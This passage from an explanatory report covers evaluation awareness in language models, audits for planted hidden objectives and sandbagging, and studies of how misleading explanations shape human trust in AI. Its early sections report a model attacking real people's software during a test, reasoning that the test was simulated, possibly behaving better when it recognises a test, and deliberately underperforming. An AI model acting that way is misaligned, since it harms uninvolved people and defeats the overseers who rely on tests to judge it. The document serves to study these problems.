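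A hospital can't rely on another hospital's results. For example, if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to run its own validation. They suspect the model works best on sepsis that begins before a patient reaches the hospital, which would explain some of the variation, but they can't confirm this from the scores alone.

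An alert could also help its own prediction to be scored as correct. The criteria count a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may lead a doctor to order them. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the sites switched to the new version, which suggests that this effect did not distort the comparison much.

### Language models that recognise tests

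Unlike a sepsis model, a language model may process its input differently when someone is evaluating it, because the text can contain clues that the situation is artificial. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. This recognition may show up in what the model writes or only in its activations.

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. Considering this possibility doesn't mean the model believed it, and neither would necessarily change its behaviour. If either did, good test results would be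 weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

A little arithmetic shows how much less. Let *s* be the share of cases in which a model suspects a test, *a* its rate of misbehaviour in those cases, and *b* its rate in all the others. The tester observes

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

Suppose *s* is 0.96 and a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 cases, or 1%. If suspicion makes no difference, *b* is also about 1%. But if all ten incidents come from the 40 cases without suspicion, *b* is 10/40, or 25%. The overall rate is 1% either way. Testers can examine the 40 cases separately, but the sample is small, and the model may have recognised some of those tests without writing anything about it.

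The important quantity is the difference between *a* and *b*. A model that always suspects it is being tested but behaves the same regardless would cause no problem for testers. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this property evaluation invariance and notes that Anthropic asks for it in its published principles for Claude.

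Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model suspects that nothing in the test is real. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, the earlier model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack software belonging to real people uninvolved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the scenario in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

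Newer models behaved better in these tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about whether later models improved because of better training or because they recognised the evaluation. The test results could not settle this, because both explanations predict fewer attacks in a test. Only better training would give a reason to expect fewer attacks elsewhere.

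One response is to watch what models do in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits that search for failures. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening in the newest models, some faster than AISI had expected.

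### Looking for test-awareness inside a model

If a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its output, researchers have to look for the recognition in its activations. In 2025, Anthropic researchers measured the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations on test-like and ordinary prompts, then subtracted it from the model's activations during alignment tests. This made the model less likely to treat the tests as tests, and in some of them it misbehaved more often.

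This suggests that some of the model's good behaviour came from recognising the tests. It doesn't give the model's true rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use, because the subtraction may have changed other things too. Still, the researchers learned something they could not have learned from the original test scores, and they did so without a full account of the mechanism. Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme requires no more than that.

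Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test influenced what it did. According to cheema, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

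The 43% is compatible with AISI's 96%, because the two figures come from different tests and a model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. In the formula above, the 43% is evidence of how often awareness matters, but not of how far apart *a* and *b* are. The measurement also depends on the tools detecting the awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

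### Searching a model for a planted aim

Researchers can test whether access to a model's internals helps people discover a hidden fault by planting one and asking others to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to do whatever it had learned that reward models favour, including things no user would want. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training, and they have quirks. The researchers invented some for the experiment, including a preference for recipes with chocolate, so the language model put chocolate in dishes where it didn't belong.

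Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had access to its parameters and training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams used a mixture of methods, including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts.

Only one team worked without the additional access, so its failure may have been bad luck. The three successful teams could see both inside the model and its training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much each kind of access helped. This matters in practice because an outside auditor may get neither. An aim that researchers plant through training may also be easier to find than one that develops by accident.

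Newer studies use more models. In December 2025, AISI published an auditing game that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The team looking for sandbagging could not reliably tell the altered models from the normal ones.

AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark, contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that it doesn't disclose when asked. An AI agent searched for these behaviours using different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside a model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts and read the answers, especially ones that used another model to write many varied prompts. Some tools that produced useful evidence by themselves didn't improve the agent's results, because finding the planted behaviour also depended on how the agent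 interpreted the evidence.

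## How misleading explanations win trust for a bad model

A post-hoc explanation can lead people to approve a model that they would reject if they could read the model directly. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) demonstrated this in *How do I fool you?* with law students and a model for bail decisions. They call an explanation misleading if people who see it judge the model differently from people who see the model itself.

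### Perfect fidelity with the wrong reason

Lakkaraju and Bastani begin with a proof that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead. They imagine a model with two input features, *x*₁ and *x*₂. People want the model to use *x*₁ and object to any use of *x*₂. The values of *x*₁ follow a bell curve around zero, and *x*₂ always equals *x*₁. The correct label is 1 if *x*₂ is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. Now compare a black box with an explanation of it:

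- The black box outputs 1 if *x*₂ ≥ 0.
- The explanation outputs 1 if *x*₁ ≥ 0.

The permitted and forbidden features are always equal, so the explanation's output always matches the model's and the explanation has 100% fidelity. But it attributes the model's predictions to the permitted feature, when the model actually uses the forbidden one.

Real features rarely match perfectly, but one can often stand in for another, as a zip code can for race. A further theorem covers such cases. Suppose users trust a model if its explanation names the right features and gives a different output in at most a share ε of cases. A misleading explanation of an untrustworthy model then exists whenever

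*L* + 2*R* + *A* ≤ ε.

Here *L* is the error of the best explanation of any kind. *R* is how often the model disagrees with the best substitute model that uses only features people accept. *A* is the additional error from requiring the substitute's explanation to name the right features too. *R* counts twice because the proof switches from the model to the substitute and back, and each switch can add that much error. If *L* is 1%, *R* is 2% and *A* is 1%, the total is 6%, so anyone satisfied with 94% fidelity can be misled.

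An explanation can be misleading even when nobody intends to deceive. A method that selects rules only for high fidelity to the model's predictions can replace a feature the model uses with another that is closely correlated with it.

### The bail experiment

Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students for the experiment, all of whom knew at least something about bail decisions. The students marked which of 37 facts about defendants a model should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender were the clearest choices to leave out. The students most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

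The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students most wanted. They trained it on the records of about 32,000 defendants to predict who would flee or commit another crime while on bail. It was right in 83.3% of test cases. One of its rules rated a Black man who doesn't pay rent as risky. The model was a readable list of such rules, so the researchers could also ask people what they thought of the model itself.

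The researchers produced three explanations with software that searches for a short set of rules imitating a model, each time changing which facts the rules had to avoid or include. One rule classifies a defendant charged with a felony as risky if he has missed a court date before and has at least one earlier arrest.

In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one explanation, chosen at random. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

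| What the students saw | Fidelity | Names race and gender | Names jail and missed court dates | Trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so 9.1% is presumably one person out of 11. The difference between 70% and 88% is only one or two people and could easily be chance. The effect of leaving out race and gender is much clearer, since trust rose from about one person in ten to about eight in ten. The students' written reasons also depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared.

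The researchers had warned everyone beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. This meant that a list of rules without race didn't show that the model ignored race. The warning evidently didn't stop most students from concluding that the model ignored it.

The misled students had a mostly accurate picture of the model's decisions but were wrong about what it based them on. The rules in the most trusted explanation gave the same output as the model in 98.2% of cases, so a court that used those rules instead would have treated nearly all defendants the same way. The students' mistake is serious if using race is wrong in itself. But someone who objects mainly to unequal outcomes should be almost as worried about the rules that don't mention race as about the model.

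### Data scientists and scrambled charts

Professional data scientists also misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Six used charts of a readable generalised additive model, and the other five used SHAP charts of a black-box model.

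The exercise contained six common problems. In one, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate a clumsy way of filling in missing data. The predictions therefore jumped at 38, but only four of the 11 participants found this suspicious. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

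The team then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw scrambled charts, with the factor names rearranged so that the least important factors appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as confident in the explanations and about as willing to deploy the model as everyone else. One of them wrote that the pattern in the scrambled charts "makes actual sense". Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model ready for deployment.

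Only 5.6% of people could accurately say what the score on the chart for a single prediction meant, and only 1.9% could do so for each of the other two kinds of chart. People with more machine learning experience were less willing to deploy the model, though the team found this in an analysis it hadn't planned.

The survey gives some support to Rudin's case for readable models. People who used the readable model's charts read them more accurately than SHAP users read theirs, and were more suspicious of the model when the charts were scrambled. But the two tools draw their charts differently, so better design may explain part of the difference.

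### Reasons with no content

Even an empty explanation may win trust. In a well-known experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copying machine. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without hearing a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copying machine, 93% agreed.

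Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. A placebic explanation, like a placebo pill, has no active content. Thirty people used a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch.

Ten people saw no explanations. Another ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten read about calories and nutritional values and saw how certain the system was of its recommendation. Everyone then rated statements about the app from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

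| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations (median) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data (median) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

With ten people in each group, these results are only suggestive. The detailed explanations weren't true either, because the app had no algorithm and just displayed meals the researchers had prepared. The experiment therefore compares empty explanations with detailed invented ones.

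Eiband and colleagues recommend that other researchers include a group that gets empty explanations. If a study compares explanations only with no explanations, researchers can't tell whether people responded to the content or just to being given a reason.

Misleading explanations can also raise trust when people can barely judge the answer themselves. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), 162 people used an unreliable system for a task whose answers are hard to assess. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations trusted the system significantly more than those who saw only its predictions.

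### The illusion of explanatory depth

People may also trust a model because they overestimate how well they understand it. Many people think they know how bicycles or tides work until someone asks them to explain. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether SHAP explanations produce this illusion.

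Their participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a model's estimate of the borrower's risk of default. Colours showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate, according to SHAP. One group was made up of 107 online workers. A moderator supervised the other group, 40 people from a university mailing list. At each stage, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings.

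| Stage | Online | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the predictions | 4.33 | (skipped) |
| After exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After a test on new loan requests | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions about what the model would predict. The online group got 2.66 right on average and the supervised group 2.85, compared with 1.86 for guessing. After seeing their results, the online group rated their understanding lower than before they saw any explanations.

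A lower rating after a bad result isn't surprising, and the test was hard, since most questions required people to place the model's estimate in the right fifth of the scale. No group took the test without having seen the explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations taught people anything. But people felt they understood more after exploring them, and this feeling was a poor guide to how well they could predict the model.

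SHAP may encourage the illusion because its scores don't show how facts act together. Participants who watched the colours for a while often noticed that a fact's effect varied from borrower to borrower. They then had trouble deciding which cases were typical.

### Comparing an explanation with your own

In most of these studies, people seem to have judged an explanation by whether it matched what they expected. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned this idea into a formula for heat maps. They propose that people start by assuming an AI will classify a picture as they would. People then compare its heat map with the one they would draw themselves to justify each possible label. In symbols,

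P(label | map) ∝ P(label) × exp[−λ(1 − *s*)].

P(label) is how likely the person thought the label was before seeing the AI's map. The similarity between the AI's map and the person's own map for that label is *s*, which is 1 if the two maps are identical. The number λ sets how much a mismatch counts.

Suppose someone is 80% sure that an AI will label a photograph "toaster" and gives "quill" the other 20%. The AI's heat map looks little like the one she would draw for a toaster (*s* = 0.2) but very much like the one she would draw for a quill (*s* = 0.9). If λ is 5, seeing the map multiplies her odds on "quill" by exp(5 × 0.7), or about 33. She is now 89% sure that the AI's answer is "quill".

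Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs, 59 of which the AI had misclassified. Some people guessed which of two labels the AI had chosen, with or without its heat map. Others outlined the regions they thought were important for each label. The theory's predictions for the photographs correlated at 0.86 with the guesses of people who saw the maps.

This reasoning works well if the heat map is faithful, but the formula has no term for the possibility that it isn't. Something similar could explain the bail experiment. The law students expected an acceptable model to consider a defendant's record and ignore race, so rules that did this made the model look acceptable. This explanation goes beyond what Yang and colleagues tested, because they measured guesses about labels, not trust. It fits the diet app less well, since the app's empty reasons contained nothing to compare and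 had, at most, the form people expect of a reason.

The same habit can sometimes make people resist a misleading explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw an AI's prediction with a "bogus" explanation that was plausible but unfaithful. People tended to stay with their own intuition, and those who saw bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI. People who already have an opinion about a song may be harder to persuade than people judging an unfamiliar model.

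### What would protect people

One remedy is to let people question the explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the six remaining law students a tool that produced different explanations of the bail model on request. For example, a student could ask how the model treats defendants of different races and get separate rules for each. Only one of the six trusted the model, close to the result for students who read the model itself. Six people is a very small sample, though, and this kind of tool helps only if users think to ask about race.

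The tool's answer also wouldn't prove that the model uses race. Rudin pointed out that a surrogate can include race even when the model uses only factors related to it. A more reliable test is to change only the race in a defendant's file and run the model again. The same test shows where the explanation in the proof fails: when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is −1, the black box outputs 0, but the explanation predicts 1. Lakkaraju and Bastani similarly recommend explanations that capture which features cause the model's output. But a dishonest developer could make the model give unbiased outputs on such artificial cases, as the models built to fool LIME and SHAP do.

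Afroogh and colleagues cite Hoffman's analysis of 34 explainable AI systems, which found that interactive explanations contributed most to users' understanding but were the least used. An experiment with 119 machine learning practitioners gives less reason for optimism about interactive tools. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked the practitioners five questions about a census model like the one from 2020. Some participants had static charts, some had interactive tools, and a control group had an ordinary programming setup without built-in explanations.

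| | Control group | Static charts | Interactive tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 19.7 minutes | 3.9 to 4.6 minutes | 3.3 to 4.6 minutes |
| Correct answers | 59% | 42 to 44% | 41 to 42% |

The researchers had written some wrong answers to look right at a glance or to agree with common beliefs about income, and people with tools often chose those answers. The interactive tools took more mental effort than the charts but didn't produce better answers. Readable models didn't help much either, since people with charts of a generalised additive model did only slightly better than people with SHAP charts.

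This doesn't show that explanations are harmful in themselves. The control group had to find or write code to answer the questions, which may have made them think harder, and they could also open a hint that showed one of the charts. But the results suggest that people need more than a tool they can explore freely. The law students could use the model's explanation to answer a specific question, while many practitioners found the interactive tools confusing or used them to confirm what they already believed.

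Another option is to test people's understanding before they rely on it. In Chromik and colleagues' study, 85% of the supervised group and 69% of the online workers agreed that the procedure helped them judge how well they understood the model. Writing down how the model worked made the supervised group less confident but had no significant effect on the online workers, who spent less time on it. Only the test results clearly lowered the online workers' confidence. A bank could give its loan officers a similar test, provided it lets them see the model's actual answers.

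*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations based on fairness criteria in simulated parole decisions. The explanations slightly improved people's decisions but did not significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice too readily.

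## How explanations change reliance on single predictions

The law students in the bail experiment judged a whole model, but most people who use AI at work have to decide in each case whether to follow it. Researchers can use cases with known answers to measure whether explanations help people make this decision well.

### How researchers measure overreliance

In a typical experiment, people work through some cases that the model gets right and some that it gets wrong. One group sees only the model's predictions, and the other also sees explanations. The researchers then compare the two groups' accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions. If the group with explanations is less accurate when the model is wrong, the explanations have increased overreliance.

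A single figure for overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose every case is a yes-or-no question, and the model is right in a share *p* of cases. People follow it in a share *a* of the cases it gets right and a share *o* of the cases it gets wrong. Their accuracy is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*).

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and people follow it in 85% of the cases where it is right and correct it in 50% of the cases where it is wrong. They are then right 78% of the time. If an explanation makes them 5 percentage points more likely to follow the model whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises to 81%, although they are no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. With a model that was wrong more often than right, the same explanation would make them less accurate.

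Agreement with a wrong prediction also isn't proof that the model misled anyone, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) points to a better approach, which compares people's decisions on each case with and without the AI's support. For decisions about quantities, such as drug doses, researchers can calculate how far the advice moved someone:

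influence = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose).

A doctor who first chooses 100 ml an hour, sees a recommendation of 200 and settles on 150 has an influence score of 0.5.

### A biased model in a medical trial

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

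All the clinicians first diagnosed two patients without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw six patients with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The team randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps as well, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

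| | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't (the table's rounded figures give 2.2), but the difference isn't statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps may have made the harm almost 3 points worse, or undone more than 7 points of it, nearly two thirds. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, but a useful benefit is also consistent with the data. Even clinicians who saw heat maps lost about 5 points or more, so the heat maps were not enough to prevent the harm.

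The effect of heat maps on the standard model is also uncertain. The gain of 4.4 points is larger than the gain of 2.9, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

The biased model mainly led clinicians to diagnose conditions that the patients didn't have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected people to notice the problem, because the heat maps highlighted only areas unrelated to the condition. Fok and Weld would point out that noticing a bad reason doesn't reveal the right diagnosis, but in this trial it would have been enough for clinicians to rely on their own judgement instead, which was right 73% of the time.

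One possible reason they didn't is that many weren't looking for a fault. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. The participants answered an online survey and were younger than clinicians in general, so the figures may not apply exactly to hospital wards.

The trial gives a rough idea of how common such faults could be before the AI did more harm than good. Without heat maps, the gain of 2.9 points and the loss of 11.3 cancel out if about 20% of predictions come from the biased model. With heat maps, the gain and loss cancel out at about 33%. Both percentages are very imprecise because they combine uncertain estimates.

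### Explanations and sources from a language model

A chatbot usually adds supporting details to its answer without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) calls these details an explanation, meaning reasons for the answer, not an account of how the model reached it. The study tested how such explanations affected 308 US adults.

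Each person answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, and saw one answer to each from "Theta", an imaginary language model. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers using ChatGPT and Perplexity. Half of the answers were wrong. Half came with an explanation, and half came with three links to real and relevant web pages. The first two rows of the table give people's accuracy. The other two, calculated from the first two, show what overall accuracy would be if Theta were right 50% or 90% of the time and people behaved the same way.

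| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Overall, Theta right 50% of the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Overall, Theta right 90% of the time | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to give Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. When people got both, the explanation cancelled most of the sources' protection against wrong answers.

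The best choice therefore depends on the model's accuracy. Sources alone gave the best results in the experiment, but an explanation with sources would do better if Theta were right more than about 57% of the time. Current language models are right much more often than that on most factual questions. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would then add explanations, and its users would accept more of the remaining errors.

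People were worse than chance when Theta was wrong because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own. Without explanations or sources, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (78.2%) than when it was right (67.2%). These questions make the experiment a hard test, and people who know more about a subject may respond differently.

Explanations also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. When Theta gave a correct answer with no explanation or sources, people wanted to ask one 71.4% of the time, compared with 28.2% when it added an explanation. When the answer was wrong, the rate fell from 65.3% to 27.6%, even though another question might have exposed the mistake.

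### Contradictions and clicks

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People were right 30.3% of the time when a wrong answer had a contradictory explanation, and 16.7% of the time when the explanation was consistent.

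This suggests that people do read explanations and can use the mistakes in them. But the researchers had not added the contradictions deliberately, and only three questions contained them. People may have found those questions easier for other reasons. A better language model would also contradict itself less often, so people would see this warning sign less often, even though its answers could still be wrong.

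Few participants used the sources much, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on one. People opened the evidence far more often in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, where it was inside the system. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not have caused the whole difference.

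Participants spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they didn't. Some wrote that links made an answer more credible, which could be dangerous if the links were fake or irrelevant.

### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Many early studies seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. But in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that in many of these studies the AI was more accurate than the people, so people improved just by following it more. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so letting it decide would have been more accurate.

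Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI performed about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. For the reviews, the team discouraged blind agreement by paying a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which the AI could not reach alone.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence, as a percentage, were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw highlighted words that had influenced the AI were right 88% of the time. The results for books and logic questions were similar. People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's answer and confidence.

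The averages combined two opposite effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A person wrote the explanations for the logic questions, giving a short argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. Such an argument can persuade people without helping them check the answer.

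Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw explanations were about 5 percentage points more accurate than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious, so people learned to be wary of the AI.

An accurate confidence score is hard to beat. The AI made eight mistakes on the 50 beer reviews, and seven were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. The same was true of the book reviews. Someone who simply took more care when confidence was low would have focused on nearly all the mistakes.

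This worked partly because the team had first corrected the AI's confidence scores, which didn't match how often it was right. Neural networks often have this problem. The correction depends on new cases resembling the old ones, so the X-ray classifier from hospital A might still give high scores to its mistakes at hospital B.

### Readable models and obvious mistakes

Rudin's inherently interpretable models avoid unfaithful explanations, but people may still use them badly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in experiments with 3,800 people. Participants saw models that made the same predictions but differed in how many input features they used and whether people could see how they worked.

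Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see the workings of a model that used few inputs were better at predicting its output. They therefore understood it better by a test that both Rudin's side and the defenders of approximate explanations accept. But they were no better at following the model when doing so would have helped them. When the model made a sizeable mistake, people who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting it. The researchers think the extra information overwhelmed them.

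Bansal and colleagues list one result from this work, in which online workers estimated house prices. The workers' own estimates were wrong by an average of $331,000, the model's by $200,000, and estimates made with the model's help by $232,000. On average, people's changes made the model's predictions worse.

These results don't weaken Rudin's case that engineers and experts can find faults in readable models in advance. The doctors who found the asthma rule in the pneumonia model were examining the model, not hurrying through a series of predictions. But a hospital that installs a readable model can't assume that the staff who use it will catch its mistakes.

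### Neurosurgeons and heat maps

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues compared 16 explanation methods and chose to study SmoothGrad heat maps because they most faithfully reflected how the team's network reached its output. The network classified brain tumours called gliomas as grade IV, the most aggressive kind, or as grade II or III.

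In the study, 35 neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training, each graded 25 MRI scans. They made a first judgement alone, could change it after seeing the AI's prediction, and could change it again after seeing the heat map. Average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heat map as well. The last increase was not significant (*p* = 0.35). The AI alone was right on 88.0% of the scans, so the doctors and the AI did not achieve complementary performance.

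The study reports every change of mind across 759 decisions, which makes it possible to calculate accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions.

| | Doctor alone | With prediction | With prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right (670 decisions) | 86.0% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong (89 decisions) | 56.2% | 47.2% | 48.3% |

After seeing the prediction, doctors changed 44 decisions, always to agree with the AI. Thirty-six of these changes were right and eight were wrong. The heat map led to only 13 more changes, nine right and four wrong. It therefore didn't noticeably increase overreliance or undo the overreliance the prediction had caused.

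The doctors had already considered the scan twice before they saw the heat map, so it had little chance of changing their minds. The study also had no group that took a third look without a heat map. Jin and colleagues blame the heat maps themselves, which show which parts of the scan were important to the network but not what it detected there.

The doctors also rated how closely each heat map matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10. The map for one scan that the AI graded correctly averaged 3.1, while the map for another that it graded incorrectly averaged 4.1. This pair would have misled a doctor who trusted the AI more whenever the map looked sensible.

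### Doctors choosing doses

Treatment decisions are harder to study because there is often no agreed right answer. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses for patients with sepsis. An AI recommendation shifted the dose of intravenous fluid by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors chose without it. Explaining the recommendation with a list of the most important factors made no real difference to its influence, as the shift was then 85 ml an hour.

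Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. Studies that only ask people whether an explanation helped can therefore give the wrong impression of how it affected their behaviour.

The same team later tracked the eyes of 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024). Some of the AI's recommendations were deliberately unsafe. Doctors fixated on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when its advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all the additional attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference the study was too small to assess. The doctors seem to have noticed that something was wrong, but there is no clear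 sign that they turned to the explanations to find out what.

### Studies in which explanations helped

Explanations have improved decisions in some studies, including the maze experiments, where a highlighted route let people see the AI's mistake. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on clinicians. Of the 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

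Two of the five favourable studies also found that explanations were more likely to reduce performance when the AI was wrong. Explanations can still improve performance overall, as the formula at the start of this section shows. If the AI is usually right, people can gain more by following its good advice than they lose by following its bad advice. A hospital might reasonably accept that trade-off, but it shouldn't rely on explanations to help staff catch the AI's errors.

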